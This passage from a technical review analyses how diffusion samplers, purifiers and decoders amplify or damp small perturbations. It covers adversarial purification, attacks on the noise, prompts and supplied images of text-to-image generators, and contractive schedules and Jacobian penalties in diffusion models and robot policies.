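The effect of purification may depend on the classifier. When Lee and Kim placed a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy fell from 69.03% without purification to 58.24% with 100 noising steps and 52.97% with 200. Perhaps this classifier was already insensitive to most off-manifold changes, so removing them helped little, while the purifier still replaced some useful detail.

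Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that gradient-based attacks on the complete system effectively target the diffusion model instead of the classifier, so that the purified images follow an adversarial distribution. This is consistent with the formula Jᵀw, which gives more weight to changes that the purifier lets through. A purifier can therefore contract almost every random change and still fail to return an attacked image to the natural images of its true class.

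Training can also change how a purifier responds to attacks. Liu and colleagues reshaped adversarial changes to resemble Gaussian noise, then fine-tuned diffusion models on noisy images that contained them. Robust accuracy against PGD with EOT rose from 42.19% to 46.48% for DDIM and from 47.27% to 51.46% for DDPM. It also rose when the attacker knew the random draws, so the improvement did not come only from unpredictability. They did not measure compression rates, so the gain could come from stronger contraction in general or only along attack directions.

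A purifier must also contract inputs towards a useful image. One that turned every input into the same grey square would have a compression rate of zero but would be useless. Liu and Wei's purifiers pull attacked images towards the purified clean image, which lies some distance from the original and may already be misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% without a purifier to about 86% with DDPM. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to local perturbations and similarly found that they seldom restored the original response and more often smoothed perturbations into one consistent direction.

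### Is unpredictable noise a legitimate defence?

A defender can draw new noise for every image and keep it secret, so an attacker would not normally know it. Testing with fixed randomness measures the purifier's contraction, but it assumes a stronger attacker than many systems face. Liu and colleagues note that this assumption would be realistic if the attacker knew the random number generator's seed. They still treat randomness as a useful part of the defence and propose adding more of it.

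Liu and Wei call the extra robustness from varying draws gradient masking, meaning that the defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness. The term covers two effects. A poor attack may fail to find the change that works best on average over all draws, which better gradients or more computing can fix. But even that change will usually work less well on a particular draw than one made for that draw, and an attacker who cannot predict the draw cannot overcome this disadvantage.

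For an attacker with a single attempt, the true robust accuracy is therefore at least the accuracy under the best attack for each known draw and at most the accuracy under any attack that does not know the draw. Liu and colleagues measured 41.02% accuracy for DDPM under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per gradient. Together with the 16.8% for known draws, this suggests a range of roughly 17% to 41%, although a better attack on known draws could lower the bottom of the range.

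Liu and Wei found that attacks made for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. An attack that averaged over draws had a correlation of 0.17 with the one made for the actual draw. In their geometric model, an attack succeeds only if its component along a sensitive direction exceeds a threshold. They tested this on the classifier without a purifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards the adversarial direction. On average, accuracy dropped from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the full turn. None of the realistic attacks on the purifier had a correlation between 0.2 and 1 with the best one, so the effect of attacks in that range remains untested.

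Secret noise protects less if the attacker can try again. If an attack works for 10% of the noise draws, a single test rates the defence as 90% robust, but ten independent submissions have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, criticise single tests for this reason. They also argue that averaging gradients over all draws weakens an attack, so they target the purifications that are easiest to attack. *DiffBreak* goes further and concludes that diffusion-based purification collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission.

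A defender could purify each image many times and take a vote, so that a single lucky draw helps an attacker less. However, the vote is also more predictable than a single run, and EOT directly targets this kind of average. Lee and Kim found that an ensemble of 40 runs raised accuracy on clean images by 8.17 percentage points at the higher noise level but left robust accuracy about the same.

The computation needed for an attack also gives only limited protection. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 images of 224 by 224 pixels. That is a lot of computation for researchers running a benchmark, but it averages only about ten minutes per image on the same hardware.

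### Latent and flow-matching purifiers

Liu and Wei studied only diffusion models that work directly on pixels. They mention CLIPure, which purifies in a latent space (a network's internal representation of the image), and FlowPure, which uses flow matching. Both reportedly improve robustness, but Liu and Wei leave open whether the relation between compression rate and robustness holds for these methods. The DDIM results are the closest available comparison for a flow-matching purifier that adds Gaussian noise and then integrates a deterministic flow.

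In a latent purifier, the encoder may amplify an attack before purification starts. If the encoder multiplies the attacker's change by 5 and the purifier shrinks the result to a fifth of its size, the change left in the latent vector is as large as the original change in the pixels. A compression rate measured only inside the latent space leaves out the encoder's amplification, so a test of CLIPure would have to include the encoder and compare the remaining change with the classifier's margins in the latent space.

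## Attacks on the inputs of an image generator

In purification, the attacker wants a classifier to give the wrong label. An attacker can also target the generator itself, so that it produces a damaged image or ignores the prompt. Most text-to-image systems are latent diffusion models, whose sampler works on a compressed version of the image called the latent. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers called an embedding, an image encoder compresses any picture the user supplies, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. A small change can enter through the starting noise, the prompt or a supplied picture, and the decoder can magnify any error in the latent. A successful attack is therefore not necessarily evidence that the sampling map is sensitive.

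### How a prompt change reaches the image

Let c be the prompt embedding, M_k the Jacobian of step k with respect to the state, and B_k its Jacobian with respect to c. If c changes by a small δc while the starting noise stays the same, step k adds a change B_k δc to the state, and the later steps carry it forward just as they do the network's errors. After N steps the total change is

δx_N = Σ_k (M_N ⋯ M_{k+1}) B_k δc

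*You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a gradient that contains the same products for any quantity shared by all the steps, such as network weights or a prompt embedding.

If every M_k has a gain of at most m < 1 and every B_k has a gain of at most b, the total response is at most b/(1 − m). Contraction thus limits the response to the prompt, but the limit can be far above 1, such as 10 when m = 0.9 and b = 1.

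For Gaussian data, strong contraction even makes the output respond more fully to the prompt. Suppose α = 1 and the prompt sets the mean μ of data with variance v. The denoiser returns λx + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = v/(v + σ²). A step that multiplies the noise by q then has state gain m = q + (1 − q)λ, and its direct response to μ is exactly 1 − m. Over the whole run, the response to μ is 1 minus the product of the state gains. With v = 0.01 and noise falling from σ = 80 to zero, the exact flow shrinks a change in the starting noise to about 0.1% of its size but passes on 99.9% of a change in the mean.

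### What guidance adds

With classifier-free guidance, as with class labels earlier, the denoiser Jacobian becomes ∇D_u + w(∇D_c − ∇D_u), where D_u is the estimate without the prompt, D_c is the estimate with it, and w is the guidance weight. Because D_u does not depend on the prompt, the guided estimate's derivative with respect to the prompt is w times that of D_c. Dou and colleagues used a weight of 7.5 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which multiplies the direct response to a prompt change by 7.5 at every step, for a fixed state.

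The effect of guidance on the state Jacobian depends on how the estimates with and without the prompt differ. If the data with and without the prompt are Gaussian with equal variance but different means, μ_c and μ_u, the two Jacobians are equal, and guidance doesn't change how much the sampler amplifies or damps a change in the starting noise. The mean of the output becomes μ_u + w(μ_c − μ_u), where w is the guidance weight, so with w = 7.5, moving the prompted mean by 0.1 moves the image by 0.75.

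Guidance can also turn mild expansion into strong expansion. Suppose a noisy image almost certainly shows a dog when judged without the prompt, but the prompt rules out dogs and leaves a cat and a fox equally likely. The denoiser's eigenvalue in the direction from cat to fox might be 0.2 without the prompt and 1.5 with it. Guidance at w = 7.5 raises the eigenvalue to 9.95. For α = 1 and a step that halves the noise, the gain rises from 1.25 with the prompt alone to about 5.5 with guidance.

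### The most sensitive change to the starting noise

A small change δ of a given length to the starting noise changes the image most when it points along the leading right singular vector of the sampling map's Jacobian J (the input direction with the largest singular value). This is because |Jδ|² = s_1² a_1² + … + s_d² a_d², where s_i is the i-th singular value and a_i is the component of δ along the i-th input direction.

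The largest change is often harmless. For Gaussian data, it lies along the direction in which real images vary most. In the earlier example, where brightness supplies a quarter of the variance, the leading gain is about 14. Moving the noise by 1 in that direction changes the overall brightness by one standard deviation, and the new image is as valid as the old one. In the measurements on a trained flow model, the leading directions changed an aeroplane's shape but left it recognisable.

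An attacker who wants a defective image needs a score for defects. If g is the gradient of that score with respect to the image, the small change to the noise that raises the score most points along Jᵀg, which usually differs from the leading singular vector. Even an exact map sends some starting values to regions where real data are rare. In the two-mode example, starting values within about 0.03 of zero lead to the gap between the modes. Random noise falls in this range about 2.3% of the time, but an attacker who controls the noise can choose a value in it deliberately.

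### Experiments on the starting noise

There is little evidence on this route. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct experiment in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. They kept the prompt fixed and searched for changes to the noise that made the requested object disappear, according to several image classifiers. Human reviewers attributed over 80% of the failures found with this group of classifiers to the generator and the rest to classifier mistakes. The models tested included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, GLIDE and DeepFloyd.

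The search found connected regions of noise that produced distorted images, which are defects. Other noise produced valid, natural-looking images that did not match the prompt because they lacked the object, often showing only a background associated with it. This search tests the sampler more directly than a prompt attack does, because the text embedding never changes.

The changes could be large, however, because each noise value could move by up to 1, the standard deviation of the noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose starting noise has 16,384 values, such a change can have a Euclidean length of 128, about the same as a typical noise vector. The experiment shows that bad starting points exist, but it doesn't show that they lie close to ordinary ones.

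Dou and colleagues set a tighter limit, changing each noise value by at most 0.1, so the whole change was at most about 10% of the noise's typical length. They generated 128 by 128 ImageNet images in 30 steps and changed the noise until a ResNet-50 classifier gave the wrong label. This worked for 96.32% of 1,179 images. But the images themselves changed little. The average distance between the original and altered images on LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference, was only 0.023, and the published examples show only minor changes, so the experiment mainly tests the classifier. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) also optimises starting noise against another network, a detector of AI-generated images, and trains the detector on the results.

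The 96.32% figure also doesn't provide an estimate of the largest singular value. Dou and colleagues replace the full gradient with a shortcut that keeps the Jacobian of only one step, so their search may not follow the most sensitive direction. Two methods that computed gradients through the whole sampler succeeded only about 52% of the time, with larger visible changes. The theorem that supports the shortcut assumes contraction of a procedure that refines all the states of a run in parallel, which is a different property from contraction of the sampling map.

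The two groups also report opposite problems with full gradients. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues say that gradients vanish on the way back to the starting noise, which would fit a map that contracts in the directions their classifiers respond to. Dou and colleagues found that gradients for the network's weights grew sharply as they included more steps. Neither observation is a measurement of J, and the two are compatible because a weight gradient gains another term with every step and Dou and colleagues used guidance at 7.5.

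### Changing words and characters

The best-known prompt attack is in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the method replaced or added words in the prompt but kept the class name. The attack succeeded if CLIP, a model that matches images with text, no longer recognised the class in the generated image.

| Prompt | Edits | Success | Similarity to the original prompt |
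|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Optimised | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | Optimised | 81.2% | 0.84 |

For short prompts, random edits did almost as well as the attack, so the 91.1% mostly reflects how much a few extra words can change a short prompt. The attack did much better than random edits on long prompts, but it also changed the text more.

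Many successful attacks produce valid images of something else. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" replaced the animal with a baseball bat, which is a reasonable reading of the new prompt. Changing the sampler from DDIM to DPM-Solver only lowered the success rate on long prompts from 81.2% to 76.5%, and the attack prompts for DPM-Solver stayed closer to the originals. Du and colleagues did not vary the guidance weight, so their experiment cannot isolate its effect.

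Two of their smaller tests point to effects that arise after the text encoder. In one, they encoded prompts for a mountain and a peafowl separately and gave the sampler both embeddings. The image showed a peafowl and almost nothing of the mountain, even though the text encoder never processed the two prompts together. In the other, they started with a prompt for a silver salmon and switched early in the run to one for a feather, which produced a feather with the outline of a salmon. In terms of the sum above, the later steps carried the early effect of the first prompt forward instead of erasing it.

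*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) separates the encoder from the sampler more systematically. Its attack uses only the text encoder and changes one to four characters to move the embedding as far as possible. They then replace the text encoder with one trained to resist such changes and leave the rest of the generator unchanged. The table gives the average CLIPScore, a measure of how well the image matches the original caption, for MS-COCO captions.

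| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With robust encoder | SDXL | With robust encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

When two characters of the prompt were changed, robust text encoders reduced the loss of score by about a third with the same sampler. The text encoder therefore causes a substantial part of the damage. The remaining loss does not measure the sampler's share, because the robust encoders' output still changes under attack.

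The distance an embedding moves also predicts the damage poorly. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original encoder, changing one character lowered the cosine similarity of the embeddings to 0.56, and the score was 27.53. With the robust encoder, changing four characters lowered the similarity to 0.49, only slightly less, but the score was 20.25. This may be because the similarity is computed from one vector per sentence, while the sampler receives one for every token.

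Abad Rocamora and colleagues barred their attack from creating new English words. Without this restriction, it turned "bear" into "beer" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the generator correctly drew the new object. Some clear errors remained with the restriction, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 drawing a footballer after two characters were changed in a caption about a bear.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) likewise attributes the prompt sensitivity of Stable Diffusion to its text encoder. But training against perturbed embeddings may help too. According to *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL models trained this way outperformed ordinary ones on perturbed prompts in about 65% and 66% of cases. The paper defines this figure as the share of cases the new models won, but labels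 lower values as better.

Newer generators are still sensitive to wording, even without an optimised attack. *MetaLogic* (2025) compares images from logically equivalent prompts on Flux.dev and DALL-E 3. The images failed to match in 54% of cases when the rewording only swapped the order of terms, and in 86% when it applied the distributive law. The errors include missing and duplicated objects, which are real failures, but also shifted positions, which can occur between two valid images of the same scene. These tests cover the whole system, and interpreting "and" and "or" depends largely on its language components.

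### Perturbing a supplied picture

Most attacks on input images come from people trying to protect those images. AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Glaze and Mist add a faint pattern to a photograph or artwork to make it hard for a diffusion model to edit or imitate. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) investigated which part of the generator these patterns exploit.

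In a typical edit, the image encoder produces a latent, the editor adds noise to it, and the sampler denoises it under a new prompt. With fixed randomness and deterministic denoising, a small change in the picture passes through the product

(decoder Jacobian) · (sampler Jacobian) · α · (encoder Jacobian)

Xue and colleagues normalised the pixels and the latent, and found that the latent could move about ten times as far. They then attacked the latent directly, bypassing the encoder, with a limit nearly ten times the pixel limit. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well, so they concluded that the encoder is the weak point.

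Their evidence suggests that the denoiser does not amplify these changes much, but it does not suggest that the denoiser removes them. If the denoiser correctly predicts the noise added to a perturbed latent, subtracting that noise restores the latent with its perturbation. Xue and colleagues also observed that edits of protected pictures resembled images decoded directly from the perturbed latents, without denoising. A sampler that contracted strongly in these directions would have produced results closer to edits of the clean pictures.

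Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, found that nearly all attacks designed for latent diffusion models fail on models that work directly on pixels, and that these pixel models can even remove the protective patterns. This supports attributing the attacks' effect to the encoder, because without one the sampler receives only the faint pixel pattern. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) similarly reports that attacks on personalised models, which users fine-tune on a few pictures, lost much of their effect when they could not use the encoder's gradients. However, that experiment concerns training on perturbed latents, so it does not measure the gain of a fixed sampler.

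An attack can target one part of a model and cause a failure in another. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) compares attacks aimed at different modules of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that produces variations of a picture. Attacks on the encoder gave a PSNR of 15.58 dB and attacks on the decoder gave 15.05 dB, nearly the same damage. But a perturbation of the input picture passes through the encoder before it reaches the decoder, so the decoder result may also depend on the encoder's sensitivity.

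*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that edits of protected pictures can match the prompt better than edits of unprotected ones. It attributes this to the sampler replacing noisier areas with new content. A protective pattern can thus reduce how much of the original survives but help the edit follow its prompt, so whether the protection worked also depends on which of these effects its user cares about.

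### Errors that the decoder magnifies

No later step can correct an error that the decoder magnifies. In *RB-LDC*, Jeong, Jeon and Kim (2026) measured how strongly decoders respond to small changes in different latent directions, after rescaling the latents to have equal variance in every direction. For blocks of latents from the VA-VAE autoencoder, the largest average squared gain was 408 times the smallest, which is a ratio of about 20 in terms of length.

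Differences in the decoder's gain across latent directions can change which perturbation of the starting noise alters the image most. Suppose the sampler has gains of 2 and 0.5 in two latent directions, and the decoder has gains of 1 and 20 in the same two directions. The combined gains are 2 and 10, so the direction that the sampler contracts produces the larger change in the image. The leading singular vector of the sampler alone would give the other direction.

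Jeong and colleagues also corrected errors in a diffusion model's estimates of the clean latent. On average, removing the same amount of latent error reduced the image error more when the removed error lay in directions to which the decoder was sensitive. They then inserted an invertible linear layer that gives those directions a stronger signal relative to the noise. When they added random noise to VA-VAE latents, one version of the layer lowered the average FID by 17.1 compared with spreading the same signal energy evenly.

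This protects against random noise but not against an attacker, and it did not improve ordinary generation. With an exact score and exact integration, an invertible layer leaves the distribution of generated latents unchanged. Jeong and colleagues trained diffusion transformers on the recoded latents, and these had a higher FID than the standard model after both 150,000 and 400,000 updates.

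## Samplers and models designed to contract

Most of the models in the attack and purification experiments were trained for image quality, and any contraction was a by-product. Some designers try to build in contraction by changing the noising process, the time parameterization of the sampling equation, or the network's Jacobian. Once the units for measuring a perturbation at the start and end of sampling are fixed, only changing the Jacobian clearly affects how much a sampler with small steps amplifies or damps it.

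### A noising process that enlarges the signal

In *Contractive Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Tang and Zhao (2024) observe that nobody can guarantee an accurate learned score, so they look for a noising process whose reversal damps score errors.

Ordinary variance-preserving noising shrinks the signal as it adds noise, so its reversal pushes states apart. This push is the I in the matrix (β/2)(I + 2H), which governs small differences between two stochastic runs with shared noise. Tang and Zhao let the signal grow during noising, at the same rate β/2. The reversal then pulls states towards the origin, and the matrix becomes

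(β/2)(−I + 2H)

where H is the score Jacobian of the new process. A direction now contracts if its score eigenvalue is below 1/2, whereas the ordinary sampler needs an eigenvalue below −1/2.

Their general theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance W between generated and real data:

W² ≤ η² e^(u(T)) + (ε²/2k) ∫ g² e^(u(t)) dt

u(t) = ∫ (2(L + k) g² − 2r) ds, from 0 to t

Time runs from 0 (data) to T (noise). η is the distance between the noise distribution the sampler starts from and the one it should start from, and ε bounds the root-mean-square score error. L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact score, g² is the rate at which noising adds variance, r is the rate at which noising spreads states apart, and k is any positive number. A squared error at time t grows by at most a factor of e^(u(t)) by time 0. In most earlier processes r is zero or negative, so errors can grow. A large enough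 r makes u negative, so errors shrink. If a similar condition holds for the learned score, the error from steps of size δ is at most C√δ, where C does not depend on the length of the run.

Image data do not meet this condition. For the process above, g² = β and r = β/2, so L must stay below 1/2 at every noise level, including zero. Gaussian data meet this requirement only if their variance exceeds 2 in every direction. The bound also treats the score's contraction as expansion, because L measures magnitude without sign.

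Enlarging the signal also makes the sampler's starting distribution inaccurate. If B is the integral of β over the run, noising multiplies the signal by e^(B/2) and adds noise with variance e^B − 1. The noise's standard deviation relative to the signal never exceeds 1, so much of the image remains visible even after a very long run, but the sampler must start from pure noise. For Gaussian data with variance 4 in some direction, a long stochastic run with the exact score generates a variance of only 1.44. In Tang and Zhao's bound for strongly log-concave data, the growth of η cancels the main contraction factor, and the starting term never falls below about 13% of the data's mean squared length.

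A second version adds noise faster. Its noise has standard deviation e^B − 1, which is e^(B/2) − e^(−B/2) relative to the signal. This ratio grows without limit as B increases, so the mismatch at the start fades.

### Contraction that comes from the units

Tang and Zhao show that the second version is variance-exploding noising with a different time schedule and a growing scale, so it can reuse a network trained for the variance-exploding process. This equivalence also limits what its contraction can achieve. At a noise-to-signal ratio of 50, the signal has grown about fiftyfold, so the starting noise has a standard deviation of about 2,500 instead of 50. This makes the gain from starting noise to image 50 times smaller, but only because the units have changed. With the same network, exact integration and matching noise, both samplers produce the same image. In practice, the new process can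 still improve images by placing finite steps differently or starting at a different noise level.

A one-dimensional experiment with a single data point at −1 added the same error to the scores of an ordinary process and a contractive one. With an error level of 0.02, W was 0.245 for the ordinary process and 0.22 for the contractive one; with an error level of 1, it was 1.3 and 0.8. The contractive process was more robust by this measure, but equal absolute errors do not imply equally accurate networks, because the exact score shrinks as the state's scale grows. The experiment also cannot show the effect of an inexact starting distribution, since an exact sampler sends every starting value to the single data point.

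The image results are now of historical interest. On CIFAR-10, the second version had an FID of 2.47, against 2.50 for variance-exploding and 2.55 for variance-preserving sampling. Its Inception Score, which rewards recognisable images spread over many classes, was 10.18, against 9.68 for variance-exploding sampling. Tang and Zhao called this the best result among stochastic diffusion models of the time, though their tables list an FID of 1.97 for a model by Karras and colleagues. Adding a slight growth of scale to that model and its variants changed FID by at most 0.04. The tables do not include the spread across repeated evaluations, so differences this small are weak evidence. Tang and Zhao did not study deterministic samplers and left their behaviour as an open question.

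### Spreading the stretching over time

More recently, researchers have looked for schedules that make the velocity field smoother. Suppose a flow follows the velocity v(x, t) for one unit of time. Replacing t with a schedule τ(t) that also goes from 0 to 1 changes the velocity to τ′(t) v(x, τ(t)). Every solution still visits the same states in the same order, so the endpoint map stays the same. The velocity's Lipschitz constant at each state is multiplied by τ′(t), but the integral of the constant over time does not change. A good schedule lowers the peak Lipschitz constant by slowing down where the flow stretches or squeezes most.

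The endpoint map also puts a lower bound on that peak. If the map multiplies some small difference by G, the velocity's Lipschitz constant must reach at least |log G| at some moment. The two-mode map has a gain of 745, so its lower bound is about 6.6.

Tsimpos, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scheduling of Dynamic Transport*, derive the best clock for flows in which every point moves in a straight line from x to T(x). Along a direction that T multiplies by s, the velocity has slope

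(s − 1) / (1 + t(s − 1))

At constant speed and with s = 0.01, this slope reaches −99 at the end. The best time schedule for this direction holds the slope at log 0.01, or about −4.6, throughout. Both flows shrink a difference to 1% of its original size. When a map has many directions and varies from point to point, the best schedule is typically S-shaped, slow at the start and end and fast in the middle.

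This design is mainly meant to make the velocity easier for a network to learn, since known bounds on approximation error depend on the peak Lipschitz constant. The theory assumes a bounded domain and a map whose Jacobian is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, as in optimal transport. Diffusion's exact sampling map need not have such a Jacobian. The map T is also unknown before training, so Tsimpos and colleagues suggest learning a clock with the general S-shape.

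With the exact score, all diffusion schedules that go from unit noise to clean data also give the same map from noise to data, because they differ only in how they parametrize time and scale the intermediate samples. Only a schedule that adds noise at different rates in different directions changes the path of distributions itself and could change the map.

Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Xu (2025), in *Lipschitz-Guided Design of Interpolation Schedules in Generative Models*, choose the schedule that minimises the velocity's squared Lipschitz constant, averaged over time and the noisy data. They first show that, once the amount of added noise is tuned, all such schedules have the same error under a standard measure of divergence between random paths. They can therefore choose a schedule by how easily a solver follows the flow.

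For Gaussian data whose smallest variance is c, with no variance above 1, the optimum is

α_t² = (c^t − 1)/(c − 1), σ_t² = 1 − α_t²

with t running from noise to data. The velocity's slope in the direction with variance c is then constant at ½ log c. If c is 0.0001, the slope is −4.6, whereas under the linear schedule α = t, σ = 1 − t its magnitude peaks at about 50. The endpoint gain is √c, or 0.01, in both cases.

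A network trained on the linear schedule can run on the new one without retraining. At each step, the sampler rescales the state to match the training schedule at the same noise-to-signal ratio, evaluates the network, and converts the result back. The researchers can therefore test the effect of a schedule separately from the effect of training.

In one experiment, the data were a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and means about 63 apart. The sampler used the exact velocity and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, which evaluates the velocity four times per step. The table gives the weight of the smaller mode in 10,000 samples.

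| Solver steps | True weight | Schedule with α = t | Designed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The lighter mode can disappear in the first Euler step. At pure noise, the velocity along the line between the modes is the same for every sample, about 12.6 towards the heavier mode. A step of length one half therefore moves every sample by 6.3, while the starting values have a standard deviation of only 1. Nearly all samples land on the heavier side and stay there. The designed schedule adds signal slowly at first, so the velocity begins to depend on each sample's position before it has moved far.

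In this case, a smoother velocity field gives a steeper sampling map. Samples that start close together on opposite sides of the boundary have to end about 63 apart. The coarse sampler with the linear schedule fails because it does not separate them. Sampling with two DDIM steps had a similar defect in the earlier two-mode example. Lowering the velocity's Lipschitz constant is therefore a different goal from making the sampler contract.

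Chen and colleagues also tested Gaussian random fields. On a 128 by 128 grid, 20 solver steps reproduced fine detail much better with the designed schedule than with the linear one, whose errors grew as the grid became finer. For the Allen–Cahn and Navier–Stokes equations, they trained a network on the linear schedule and changed the schedule only for sampling. This also improved fine-scale statistics for the same number of steps. They did not test photographs or adversarial perturbations. With enough steps, a generator would be as sensitive to a chosen change in the starting noise under the new schedule as under the old one.

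### Penalising the Jacobian of a robot policy

Designers can change the endpoint map itself only by changing the learned function. *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, an ICLR 2026 paper, does this for robot control. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action, given an observation such as a camera image or the robot's joint positions. A small error can move the robot into a situation missing from its training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

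The paper writes the sampling equation as

da/dt = f(t) a + h(t) ε(a, t)

where a is the noisy action and ε the network's noise prediction for a fixed observation. The function f is negative, h is positive, and t increases with the noise. According to its theorem, sampling contracts if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of ε's Jacobian is below −f/h. For variance-preserving noising, −f/h equals σ.

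This condition has the wrong sign for sampling. Sampling runs from high t to low t, so it contracts in every direction only if the smallest eigenvalue is above σ. Gaussian data confirm this, because the exact map contracts directions with variance below 1, and the slope of the exact noise prediction exceeds σ in those directions. The step Jacobians in the paper's appendix are also consistent with this, because the predicted noise enters them with a minus sign.

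Training adds a penalty to the usual denoising loss. One version estimates the largest eigenvalue with three or four rounds of power iteration. The default version penalises the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the Jacobian's symmetric part plus 0.1 times the identity, which pushes the eigenvalues towards −0.1. If the Jacobian of ε had those eigenvalues, every deterministic step would expand. The penalty would have the intended effect if it were applied to the Jacobian of the score, which has the opposite sign. Yet samples in the paper's two-dimensional examples gather near the centres of the modes, as contraction would predict. The formulas alone therefore do not show whether the trained robot policies contract, and the paper does not report how far apart actions from different starting noises end up in its benchmark experiments.

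The experiments use two collections of simulated tasks, D4RL and Robomimic. In D4RL, which includes walking robots, a kitchen and a maze, the policies learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and rewards. In Robomimic, they imitate human demonstrations of tasks such as lifting a cube or moving an object between bins. The researchers trained every method with 10 random seeds. The table compares each penalised policy with its closest baseline.

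| Benchmark | Baseline | Baseline result | With the penalty | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, average score on 14 tasks | EDP | 61.2 | 65.7 | 14% |
| Robomimic, success rate, transformer | DBC | 0.64 | 0.78 | 20% |
| Robomimic, success rate, U-Net | Diffusion Policy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 10% |

The penalty applies only during training, so it adds nothing to the cost of generating an action.

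The D4RL average combines tasks with very different results. One kitchen task rose from 32.9 to 51.0 and accounts for 29% of the total gain over EDP. The score fell slightly on two tasks, from 46.2 to 46.0 for a running robot and from 109.8 to 109.4 for a walking one, and stayed at 110.0 on a third. The penalised policy scored higher than all five baselines on eight of the 14 tasks and tied for the highest score on one. In Robomimic, the transformer policy improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on moving objects between bins but fell from 0.57 to 0.56 on placing a cube in a square. With camera images, the U-Net policy fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the square task.

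*Contractive Diffusion Policies* reports clearer advantages with only 10% of the training data, and after the researchers added noise to the recorded actions. These results fit the idea that the penalty limits the damage from a poorly learned score, but they also fit the simpler explanation that smoothing a network helps when data are scarce, whether or not the sampler contracts.

Some of the smaller gains could also come from tuning the penalty weight, since EDP has no corresponding setting. The researchers picked the best-performing weight for each task from a range of 0.001 to 100, and the chosen weights spanned the whole range. Performance dropped when the weight was too high.

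On a real robot arm, the penalised policy succeeded more often than DBC on the harder tasks of sliding a cylinder and inserting a peg, and it solved three of the four tasks. Each result comes from 20 attempts, so its standard error would be 11 percentage points if the true success rate were 50%.

### What contraction does to variety

A sampler that contracts everywhere cannot keep distinct outcomes well apart. Suppose a map from unit noise never increases distances and produces two equally common kinds of output at least 1 apart. By the isoperimetric bound for exact maps, at least 38% of its outputs lie between the two kinds. In the two-mode mixture, the corresponding gap contains only about 2.3% of the data. A contractive map can avoid filling the gap by producing only one of the two kinds.

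These two failures have different consequences for a robot. If it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a policy that always goes left still works, but one that averages the two directions hits the obstacle. Losing an alternative is therefore often acceptable, while merging alternatives is dangerous. Narrowing the variation around one good action is useful. For an image generator, losing a kind of image is also a serious fault, because users expect varied results from the same prompt. Even narrowing the variation within each kind removes valid poses, colours and backgrounds.

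A Jacobian penalty carries this risk because it can pull the network away from an exact score, which clipping the denoiser's output cannot do. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* offers two safeguards, a small weight on the penalty and an option to apply it only in the late steps. Applying it late should help if the modes have already separated by then. In the two-mode example, contraction at very low noise would mostly narrow each mode, while contraction around σ = 0.97 would oppose their separation.

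The paper argues that a moderate penalty preserves distinct modes, but its only evidence is two-dimensional examples. Its robot experiments measure reward and success, which can stay high even when a policy keeps only one of several good actions. One could measure diversity by fixing an observation, generating many actions and comparing their modes with those in the demonstrations.

Tang and Zhao did not measure diversity separately either. FID worsens when a generator misses part of the data, but it also reflects image quality. The Inception Score can stay high even if a generator produces only one image for each class. With an exact score, Tang and Zhao's continuous process could lose variety only through the mismatch at the start, as in the Gaussian example where the variance fell from 4 to 1.44. Chen and colleagues measured the share of each mode directly, but only for a synthetic mixture,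 and they designed their schedule to preserve the separation between modes.
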